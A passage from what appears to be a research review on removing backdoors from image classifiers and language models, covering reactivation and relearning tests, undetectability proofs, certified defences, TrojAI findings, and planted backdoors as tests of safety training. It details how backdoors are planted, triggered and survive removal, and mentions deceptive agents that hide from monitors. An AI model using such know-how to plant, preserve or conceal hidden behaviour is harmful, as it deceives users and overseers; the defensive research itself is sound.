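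However, a search for small changes that produce a chosen label can also find adversarial examples, which work on clean networks. Zhu and colleagues ran their attack on clean networks as well:

| Network and images | ASR on clean networks | ASR after a defence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet18, road signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
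| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, what remains of the backdoor can account for about 9 points of the attack success rate, far less than the 77-point rise that the comparison with the original triggers suggests. The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is better evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a similar search in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, and at first it also succeeded on clean networks. They changed the search so that it mostly failed on clean networks, and the altered triggers still raised the ASR of repaired networks by 66 points on average. The same alterations had little effect on images without the trigger. These results are stronger evidence of suppression than Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result.

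Some developers of removal methods now report this kind of test themselves. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that the ASR after attempted reactivation stayed below 50% in half of the scenarios, all on road signs. That result is hard to interpret without the same test on a clean network, since Zhu and colleagues' query-only attack reached 51% on clean road-sign networks. The pruning paper also reports a recovery rate, which is how often the altered inputs got their correct label. A rival method, SAU, was better at keeping the target label from returning, but its recovery rate was about the same, so the altered triggers still caused errors.

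### Retraining with a few poisoned examples

A model that still contains most of a backdoor should relearn it faster than a control model that never had one. To test this, the tester trains the treated model and the control with the same settings, on the same examples in the same order. Most of the examples are ordinary, and a few contain the trigger and are paired with the target output. The tester measures the attack success rate on separate triggered inputs as the number of triggered training examples grows, and repeats the test with different examples, because a small set may happen to be unusually easy to learn from.

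In this invented example, the third model is a copy of the control that has been through the same removal method:

| Poisoned examples | Treated model | Control | Control after the same treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 3% | 4% |
| 50 | 99% | 30% | 33% |
| 200 | 100% | 90% | 91% |

The treated model regains an ASR of 90% after 10 poisoned examples, while the control needs 200, so the treatment suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The last column rules out the possibility that the treatment made the model quicker to learn any backdoor. If the treated control had also reached 90% after about 10 examples, the test would not have shown that any of the original backdoor remained.

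If the treated model also needed about 200 examples, the test would have found no trace of the backdoor. If it needed 1,000, the treatment would have made it resistant to this particular trigger. That resistance may be useful, but it could hide remnants of the backdoor that respond to other triggers.

The number of poisoned examples matters because almost any model will learn a backdoor from enough of them. In this case, a tester who tried no number other than 200 would see 100% and 90% and might conclude that the models were alike.

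Min and colleagues used this check on image classifiers. They retrained each model for five passes through 1,000 images, which included less than 1% as many triggered images as the attacker had used. With a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, that means fewer than 25 triggered images. All five ordinary removal methods they tested had produced a low ASR, but the backdoor quickly returned in every case. The ASR rose to an average of about 82% in models treated with Adversarial Neuron Pruning and about 85% in those treated with FST, a fine-tuning method. It stayed low in networks that had never had a backdoor.

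Networks repaired by training on real triggered images with correct labels, the image-classifier equivalent of overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), also kept a low attack success rate (ASR) after retraining. For ResNet18 at the 5% poisoning rate, their mean ASR was 1.3% before retraining and 2.2% afterwards. A method that used reconstructed triggers did not keep the ASR low, which suggests that a defender who has only an approximate trigger may only suppress the backdoor.

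To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models:

W_t = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired.

One test mixes the weights of the cleaned model with those of the backdoored model and measures the attack success rate (ASR) as the backdoored model's share increases. For models cleaned by ordinary methods, the ASR rose above 20% once that share passed half. For models retrained on inputs with the real trigger and correct labels, the ASR stayed at or below 2% for most mixtures and rose only when the share passed 80%. Ordinary methods seem to stop just after the ASR falls, so a little retraining can reverse them.

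This mixing test takes little compute because it requires no training, but it does not suit every method. NEEDLE's edit subtracts the backdoor component from the weights, so a half-and-half mixture still contains half of that component even if the full edit removes all of it. A high ASR in the mixture would not show whether the fully edited model still contains the backdoor.

Min and colleagues also designed a removal method to pass the retraining check. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) trains on reconstructed triggers, but calculates each update at a point part of the way back to the backdoored model:

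minimise the average of L(W + ρ · (W₀ − W) ÷ ‖W₀ − W‖),

where W₀ holds the backdoored weights, W the current ones, and ρ sets the distance. The model therefore has to behave well even after a step back towards the backdoor. After retraining, the mean ASR was 4.6% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, and PAM cost about two points of clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 case. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks, which a defender who does not know the attack could not do, although they report that results changed little above 0.3. Since PAM was built around this check, passing it is weaker evidence of removal than it would be for another method.

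For language models, the retraining examples have to match the conditions that activated the original backdoor. If a code-injection backdoor responds only to coding requests, the examples must be coding requests that contain the trigger, since other prompts would teach the model a new backdoor instead of testing for the old one. The target behavior also affects how quickly the control model learns. A chat model has already been trained to refuse some requests, so the control may need few examples to learn to refuse after a trigger, which would leave little difference to measure.

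Kim and colleagues' figures for NEEDLE are attack success rates (ASRs) with the original trigger, so they don't show whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed. Their models would be good candidates for a relearning test because they tested NEEDLE, OSFT and methods that don't need the trigger against the same attacks. If the result for image classifiers carries over, the OSFT models with low ASRs should relearn the backdoor slowly.

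### Further training on harmless data

The tester should also run the usual persistence test, which means fine-tuning both the treated model and the control on data without the trigger. If the attack success rate rises in the treated model but not in the control, the backdoor was only suppressed. If it doesn't rise in either, that is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because such training often leaves a backdoor unchanged.

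*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes image classifiers whose backdoor stayed inactive, even when the trigger was present, until ordinary fine-tuning reactivated it. Backdoors that weren't designed to return may also do so to a smaller degree. The attack success rate of one of Cui and colleagues' backdoors rose again slightly during further clean training.

Fine-tuning can also damage the repair. If a method works by adding a mechanism that counteracts the backdoor, and that mechanism shares weights with ordinary tasks, new training may weaken it while leaving the backdoor intact. A tester should therefore fine-tune on at least one dataset close to the original task and one quite different from it, using learning rates that users would choose.

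### Comparing internal activations

A trigger that no longer affects the output may still have its old effect inside the network. To check, the tester records the network's activations on the same inputs with and without the trigger, both before and after the attempted removal of the backdoor. Some difference is expected even in a model that never had a backdoor, because any language model will represent the word "BadMagic" somehow when it appears in the prompt, so the tester uses the control to see how much difference is normal.

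If b is the direction in which the trigger moved the backdoored model's activations, the average movement along b gives a simple measure at each layer:

remaining share = (treated model − control) ÷ (backdoored model − control).

If the movement was 40 before removal and is 13 now, and the control moves by 4, the remaining share is (13 − 4) ÷ (40 − 4), or 25%. After NEEDLE, this share will be close to zero at the edited layers whether or not the backdoor is gone, because NEEDLE removes the component being measured. The tester would need a measure that NEEDLE did not use.

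Zhu and colleagues' backdoor existence coefficient covers the whole network. For each layer they pick out the units that the trigger affects most, and use a standard similarity measure to compare their activations on triggered images between two networks. The coefficient is

BEC = average over layers of [(S_treated − S_clean) ÷ (1 − S_clean)],

where S_treated is the treated network's similarity to the backdoored one and S_clean is the clean network's. If S_treated is 0.9 and S_clean is 0.6 at every layer, the BEC is 0.75. Zhu and colleagues found that it stayed high in many networks with an ASR near zero, and that networks with a higher BEC were usually easier to reactivate.

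A high BEC does not prove that a backdoor survived, though. The treated network started from the backdoored network's weights, so the two will be similar in many ways unrelated to the trigger, while a separately trained clean network has no such connection. It would be fairer to use a network repaired with the real trigger as the zero point, or to subtract the same similarity calculated on images without the trigger.

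Bouger and colleagues' Cross Activation Shift Distance allows a similar comparison for language models. A tester who knows the trigger could use it to compare a new method with OSFT. A small distance would be reassuring only if the OSFT model had passed the retraining check.

The model may still recognise the trigger without connecting it to any unwanted behaviour, so an internal difference is not necessarily a danger. If the difference is large and the model also relearns the backdoor quickly, the evidence that the backdoor was only suppressed is much stronger.

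### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A model can pass these checks and still contain a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the model. Their proofs rest on the cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

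One theorem shows that, for any procedure that trains a two-class classifier, an attacker can produce a backdoored version of the classifier that a tester cannot efficiently distinguish from the original using queries alone. The trigger is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but the model can verify. Even a tester who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two versions differ, so trigger inversion cannot work. That tester may still see that the model contains a signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

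Somebody could in principle add such a check to a large language model, so the theorem limits what query-only testing can guarantee for these models. It does not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned text, and these backdoors may be much easier to find.

Another theorem covers a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. Assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve, an attacker who controls only the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The paper gives a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer. Large language models have many layers, all of which are trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors could survive such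 training.

They also proved that any neural network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that gradient descent never changes it. Fine-tuning would not remove a backdoor from such a network, and the ASR would stay flat in both training checks. But a tester would easily notice, because the network could not learn anything new.

### When defence comes with a guarantee

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The paper's methods only query the suspect model. They assume that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check, and that the true answers follow a simple known pattern, which an attacker cannot influence.

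Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, and the attacker has corrupted the model's answers at and around some input x*. The defender can estimate the correct answer at x* from the model's answers at two other random points on a straight line through x*. The defender chooses the points so that each on its own is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs and therefore probably lies outside the corrupted region. If the points are 1 and 3 units from x* in the same direction, and the model's answers there are 12 and 16, the answer at x* should be 10. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

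The theorem guarantees that the result will be close to a value that does not depend on the attacker's choices, but small errors grow. With n input variables, the basic version needs the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error it allows in the result, or 20,000 times smaller for 1,000 variables. The paper also gives guarantees for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. These guarantees do not apply to large language models, because their inputs are not uniformly distributed and nobody knows of a simple formula that the right answers to prompts would follow.

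Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the model's full description and has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class F, with yes-or-no outputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
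3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(ε · VC(F))),

where Θ hides a constant factor and VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The defence trains a predictor on a small sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones, and predicts the answer for the input in question. It repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function.

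A rare trigger helps this defence, because the samples are then less likely to include altered answers. But ε has to be far below 1 ÷ VC(F). If a network's VC dimension were a billion, the backdoor would have to alter the answers to far fewer than one input in a billion.

Christiano and colleagues also studied which defences can run in a reasonable time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. Defence is even easier for decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random yes-or-no inputs, because the defender only has to reject inputs that end at an unusually deep leaf. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs needs such a leaf, but random inputs rarely reach one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than one chance in a million of reaching a leaf at depth 30 or more.

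Again under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works in general for circuits of moderate size, which can represent almost any practical computation. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works. Large neural networks can carry out such computations, so no single efficient defence can cover every possible network. The theorem leaves open whether defence is possible for the networks that ordinary training produces.

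The positive results don't settle that question for language models either. They concern yes-or-no answers and a randomly drawn trigger, whereas a real attacker usually chooses the trigger. Christiano and colleagues had to exclude attacker-chosen triggers because they would make undetectable backdoors too easy to insert. The results also provide a way to flag a triggered input, but flagging it leaves the backdoor in the model.

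### Certified mitigation and TrojAI's verdict

A certified mitigation is a defence with a proof that no trigger of a stated kind can succeed. One common approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this gives nearly the same output for any two inputs that are close enough together. A small trigger therefore cannot change the answer much, but the defender has to know how large the attacker's change might be, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

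The 2024 paper describes a further weakness. An attacker who corrupts the answers at x* and at all nearby inputs also corrupts their average. The smoothed model then gives the same answer throughout that region, as the theorem guarantees, but the answer is wrong. For text, it is also unclear what "nearby" should mean, since adding a single word can reverse the meaning of a request.

In the final TrojAI report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues call for more methods with theoretical guarantees. They conclude that removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

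TrojAI's fidelity score supports only part of this verdict. It shows that the language-model methods left a high ASR or damaged the model, but it does not measure whether a backdoor returns after retraining. Backdoors may therefore return even in entries that scored well, including those for image classifiers. Papers on NEEDLE and other methods published since then report much lower ASRs on language models, but a low ASR alone does not show that the backdoor will stay gone after retraining. Reese and colleagues recommend combining repairs to the model with a filter that rejects suspicious inputs at run time. The filter could still stop some attacks if part of the backdoor remains.

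## Why backdoor removal is used to test AI safety techniques

Researchers also use planted backdoors to test safety techniques that aren't meant to defend against attackers. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly, and they hope this training also removes bad behaviour they haven't noticed. Researchers can check this with a planted backdoor, because whoever planted it knows what the hidden behaviour is and how to trigger it.

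### The argument

The case for using backdoors this way has four premises:

1. Safety training has to remove bad behaviour that evaluators have not seen, because nobody can test a model on every input.
2. If a flaw arose by accident, nobody can be sure that training removed it. A model that passes every test may have no flaws left, or the tests may have missed them.
3. A planted backdoor supplies the right answer. One team inserts it and keeps the trigger secret, another applies the technique without knowing the trigger, and the first team then measures the attack success rate (ASR).
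4. An unknown natural flaw, meaning one that nobody planted, is at least as hard to remove as a planted backdoor.

If these premises hold, nobody should trust a technique to remove unknown natural flaws when it cannot remove planted backdoors blind. The premises give much weaker support for the conclusion that a technique which removes backdoors will also remove natural flaws. That conclusion requires the two kinds of flaw to respond to training in similar ways, and none of the premises establishes this.

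Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 techniques would remove unknown natural flaws, and that 18 of those 20 also remove planted backdoors. Of the other 80, 32 remove planted backdoors anyway, perhaps by exploiting some quirk in how researchers make them. Then 50 techniques pass the backdoor test, of which 18 (36%) would work on natural flaws, and 50 fail, of which only 2 (4%) would. In this example, failing the test is a good reason to reject a technique, but a technique that passes still probably doesn't work on natural flaws.

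The negative inference depends heavily on the assumption that 90% of good techniques pass. If backdoors were so hard to remove that only half of the 20 good techniques passed, 10 of the 58 techniques that failed would be good. That is 17%, only slightly less than the 20% before the test. The dispute is therefore mostly about premise 4.

### Early proposals

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discusses backdoors together with hazardous abilities that a model acquires without its developers noticing. It points out that such abilities may evade monitoring, just as Volkswagen's cars were built to evade emissions tests and simulated organisms in one experiment evolved to "play dead" when they detected monitoring.

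They proposed a competition in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors, which they thought could also guide research on hidden behaviour in general. They also proposed implanting hidden functions in models to check that detection methods can find known flaws. This second proposal needs only the negative inference that a detector is not sensitive enough if it misses a known flaw. They warned that it may be hard to tell whether an ability has been completely or only partly removed, the same problem that makes suppression hard to rule out.

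*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) relied more on the resemblance between the two kinds of flaw. It called backdoors "a microcosm for studying treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm. Backdoors are useful for this only if they resemble treacherous turns, so the claim is closer to the positive inference.

### Latent adversarial training

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used backdoor removal to test latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters the model's internal activations during training. The researchers implanted backdoors, then fine-tuned the models on clean data, without using the triggers, by one of three methods: latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training (which alters the input or, for text, its embeddings), or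 random changes to the activations as a control.

The researchers ran each method with several sizes of alteration and saved the model at several points. They then plotted clean performance against resistance to the backdoors and compared the areas under the curves formed by each method's best trade-offs.

| Task and model | Planted backdoors | Latent compared with ordinary adversarial training |
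|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | Four pasted patches | 68% greater improvement |
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | Four features already present in photographs | 1.5% greater improvement |
| Recognising descriptions of injuries, DeBERTa-v3-large | Eight passages, each repeated 250 times with the wrong label | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Text generation, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Anthropic's preference data | Eight keywords that produce nonsense | Better |
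| Text generation, Llama-2-7B-Chat, BeaverTails data | The same eight keywords | Worse |

The first two rows matter most for the argument because a classifier that has learned to react to an object in an ordinary photograph resembles one that has picked up a false association by accident. Latent adversarial training lost almost all of its large advantage on these backdoors, so its success against backdoors triggered by patches is poor evidence that it would remove natural flaws.

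The language-model results are worse. The methods ranked in opposite orders on the same backdoors in the same model, depending on the fine-tuning data. With some settings, all three methods, including the random control, made the planted output more probable. (*Sleeper Agents* had also reported a case in which adversarial training strengthened a backdoor.) In addition, Casper and colleagues measured the loss on the planted output, not the ASR. A higher loss shows that the output became less probable, but the model could still have been producing it.

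Casper and colleagues did not use the backdoor triggers in training, but they did rely on them to choose settings. They chose which layer to alter by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, and only someone with the triggers could identify the checkpoints on the best trade-off curve. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that they know no principled way to choose the size of the alteration. A developer facing an unknown flaw would therefore struggle to tell whether a run had weakened or strengthened it.

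Later work has sometimes overstated these results. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) cites the 2024 study as showing that the technique significantly improves robustness to backdoors, which is accurate for patches in images but not for text generation.

### Testing interpretability tools

Interpretability tools are meant to help people understand what a network has learned, and researchers can plant a backdoor to check whether a tool's explanations are correct. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. Four were triggered by a patch, four by a change in the style of the whole image, and four by an object in the photograph. For example, a fork made the classifier label the image a cicada.

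Researchers first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a model's decision. The images contained a trigger patch, so the tools only had to highlight it. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine methods that don't need examples of the trigger and instead generate or assemble images that the network gives a chosen label. For each method, 100 people used the results to try to pick the real trigger from eight options. People chose correctly no more than half the time with any method, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. None of the methods worked on the style triggers. TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse designed for finding backdoors, was among the least successful.

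These tasks were easier than a real audit, where nobody supplies the wrong label or a list of eight possible causes. Even so, Casper and colleagues hesitate to conclude that a tool that fails is useless, because they used only 12 backdoors and one kind of question. The object triggers also worked on only 31% to 43% of images, versus at least 82% for the other types, so a tool might miss them because the classifier had not learned them well.

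In the TrojAI programme, knowing a backdoor's trigger helped researchers avoid wrongly concluding that the sparse autoencoders they had trained had found the backdoor. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one model, the word "playfully" triggered the backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that in several layers, text with and without this word shared fewer features in the backdoored model than in a clean one, which seemed to reveal a backdoor feature. But the difference also appeared when they compared only harmless text, including text with "talkative", a word of similar frequency that triggered nothing.

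### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML 2024, a machine-learning security conference, asked participants to find backdoors in language models that had gone through alignment training. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers at ETH Zurich started with a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 fine-tuned on Anthropic's data. They reversed some of the human preferences used to train its reward model, then used reinforcement learning to transfer the backdoor to the language model. One of the triggers was "CalatheaOrnata", placed at the end of the prompt.

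Removing the backdoor is a useful test of safety techniques because the same process that teaches a model to behave well also implanted the backdoor. The organisers knew the triggers and the participants did not, as premise 3 requires.

Reese and colleagues later used the "CalatheaOrnata" model to study what a trigger does inside a language model. The model refused to help rob a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the request included the trigger. The trigger also received an unusually large share of the model's attention. However, the researchers seem to have added up the attention to all seven of the trigger's tokens, which would inflate its share. They also tested only one request and did not compare the model with a clean version.

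Their test on Gemma-2 was better controlled. They compared a clean model with two backdoored ones, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously", on five prompts for each word. Each word received more attention in the model it triggered than in the other two. The prompts were the same for all three models, so the difference probably comes from the backdoor, though five prompts per word is a small sample.

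### Recent audits and removal tests

In a fully blind audit, the auditor would not know the trigger, the target behaviour or whether the model had a backdoor. TrojAI's removal rounds came close because the submitted programs received none of this information, but the teams had seen sample models beforehand.

The ToxScreen paper (Hughes, Xing and colleagues) argues that auditors cannot find a well-made backdoor unless they know the attacker's aim, because models contain countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For instance, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, and an auditor looking for any such effect would raise endless false alarms. This is a good objection to searching for every unusual behaviour, but an auditor could still look for several kinds of harm without knowing which one the attacker chose. A blind removal method also doesn't need to identify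 which behaviours are backdoors, as long as it leaves useful behaviours intact.

Their own auditors had difficulty even though they knew the aim. Even after they redesigned gradient search to disturb the model's internal refusal direction, it still recovered no planted triggers, while their scan based on the refusal weights recovered 42%. The comparison probably favours the scan, because the search had to construct a trigger, while the scan seems to have ranked a list that already contained it. Measuring the strength of the refusal direction did not help either, because it was almost the same in clean and backdoored models.

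Hughes and colleagues state that a defence which fails on their simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones, which is a version of the negative inference. This claim is easier to justify than premise 4 because it compares backdoors only with other backdoors.

Kim and colleagues' 2026 removal tests show why a technique's success against backdoors is weak evidence that it will remove other flaws. CROW removed most of the backdoors from Gemma but few of the same kinds from Qwen. If success on one model doesn't predict success on another with the same planted backdoors, developers can infer little from it about flaws of a different kind. Clean fine-tuning failed against most of the backdoors in both models, which suggests that developers shouldn't rely on it to remove rare flaws they cannot see.

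### Flaws that nobody planted

TrojAI's researchers also studied "natural trojans", flaws that a model acquires from ordinary training data and that an attacker could exploit. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows also show grass. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that associates playing fields with schools. An attacker could then disguise a military base as a school by building a football pitch there.

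The researchers first looked for clean models that detectors often mistook for backdoored ones. Across 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (7%) were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In several rounds, these models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. The misclassifications alone don't show that the models had exploitable flaws, since the detectors may have been poor at judging such models.

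In a more direct test, the researchers designed patches to make clean and backdoored road-sign classifiers misread signs, with five attempts per model for each patch size and position. In the backdoored models, this process sometimes effectively rediscovered a planted trigger. When the original sign class had a planted trigger, 73% of the small patches that worked on more than 80% of images produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

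After the researchers excluded the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. Small patches on the sign, the closest match to the planted triggers, no longer reached an attack success rate of 80%, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain black patches and random noise were usually much less effective. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, though weaker natural triggers may still be dangerous.

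These results support premise 4 only for finding flaws, since a search is more likely to find a strong planted trigger than a weak natural one. They don't show whether planted or natural flaws are easier to remove, because nobody applied a removal method to the natural flaws and measured what was left.

Other natural flaws have no patch or object as a trigger. The researchers trained a classifier on more than a million satellite images and checked how its errors varied with the hour, month, location and cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate differed between images taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and those taken at other times. The z-score, which measures how unlikely a difference is to arise by chance, was −14.3. The researchers searched many time windows for the largest score, but that search can't explain a score this extreme.

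With enough images, even a small difference can produce a large z-score. The hour may also be a stand-in for something else, such as which satellite took the picture. Whatever the cause, this flaw changes how often the model makes errors, whereas a backdoor switches on a specific behaviour. It is also unclear what complete removal would mean, since no model makes errors equally often under all conditions.

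Little work has compared planted and natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues define natural trojans as harmful behaviour learned from biases or accidental patterns in the training data, but all the backdoored models they examined had planted triggers. They suggest that natural trojans are harder to isolate and remove than planted ones, which is plausible but untested.

### Objections to the argument

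Critics can object that planted backdoors have narrow triggers, while natural flaws may affect a wide range of inputs. The satellite classifier supports this objection. Broad flaws may also be easier to remove, because they share more weights with ordinary behaviour, and training changes those weights. If so, premise 4 is false for broad flaws.

Ordinary tests should catch a flaw that visibly affects many inputs, so the backdoor test is needed mainly for flaws that appear rarely. But some broad flaws, such as a slight bias in the advice a model gives, are hard to see in any single answer. A technique's failure to remove a narrow backdoor is little evidence about whether it can remove these flaws, so researchers need a different test for them.

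Another objection is that the way researchers insert backdoors leaves traces that make the test too easy. Hughes and colleagues' models, for example, had unusual TruthfulQA scores and were generally vulnerable to jailbreaks. TrojAI's researchers found that the insertion method also affected how well linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, could recognise an active backdoor. On 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. Probe performance depended mainly on whether the model had learned to produce the target immediately after the trigger or later, with a correlation above 0.9.

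Detection can also depend on how strong the backdoor is. The best detectors from four TrojAI teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On a set with weaker backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

Traces like these undermine the conclusion that a method works because it passed the test, since it may have passed by detecting how the backdoor was implanted. A failure still counts against the method, because the traces should have made the task easier. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the clean controls the same fine-tuning, so that a method can't tell the models apart just by detecting fine-tuning.

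A more basic objection is that a model trained to misbehave on cue has no goals of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about future agents that learn to deceive because deception earns human approval, and that plan well enough to hide it from monitors. Such an agent might recognise a test from many small clues, rather than a fixed trigger, and change its behaviour. Hughes and colleagues criticise research on poisoned data for neglecting models' growing awareness of their situation.

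Defenders of the test can answer that it measures whether training changes behaviour that doesn't appear during training, whatever the reason for that behaviour. A technique that cannot remove a simple association seems unlikely to stop a capable agent from hiding its aims. But the agent's deception might rely on the same planning abilities as its ordinary work, and training could then change it more easily than an isolated backdoor. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Experiments with planted backdoors therefore give only a modest reason to doubt that a technique would work on deceptive agents, and almost no reason to believe that it would.

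Researchers may also tune their methods to the test. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked after changes in model architecture and source dataset but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the characteristics of the trigger. They think teams put much of their effort into tuning for each round. A developer looking for an unknown natural flaw cannot tune a method this way. This is the easiest objection to answer, because test organisers can keep the training recipes secret and change them.

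### How to design a fair test

A fair test would separate the people who insert the backdoors from those who remove them. The insertion team might build 60 models, 40 with backdoors and 20 clean controls that had the same amount of fine-tuning, and hand them over without saying which are which. The removal team would know the general kinds of harm to prevent, but not the triggers, the exact targets or the number of clean models. It would treat all 60 models and return them to the insertion team for scoring.

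The recipes should vary in the stage of training, the method of insertion, the strength of the backdoor, and the type of trigger and target. Some triggers should be words, and others should be topics or situations that occur naturally. At least one type should be absent from any practice models. The insertion team should report results for each type separately, because an average would hide the difference between 68% and 1.5% in the test of latent adversarial training.

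In a security test, the team that inserts the backdoor should know the removal method, because a real attacker may study the defence. The team should not know the method if the aim is to test safety techniques against accidental flaws. A backdoor designed to defeat a particular method may be harder to remove than any natural flaw, so a failure to remove it would be weak evidence about how the method handles natural flaws.

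The clean controls show whether a method damages models that have no backdoor. Without them, the removal team would have no reason to avoid such damage. The insertion team should also apply plain fine-tuning and random activation changes to copies of the backdoored models, using as much compute as the new technique does. If these simple treatments work as well as the new technique, its special features have added nothing.

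The removal team should have fixed limits on computing time, clean examples and attempts, and should choose its settings before it sees any scores. Otherwise it can try many versions and report one that passed by luck. If each of 20 versions had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%.

Both teams should agree beforehand on what counts as a pass, including the recovery rate, the allowed loss of clean performance and the result of retraining on a few poisoned examples. Even if a method removed all 40 backdoors, its true failure rate on similar backdoors could be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.
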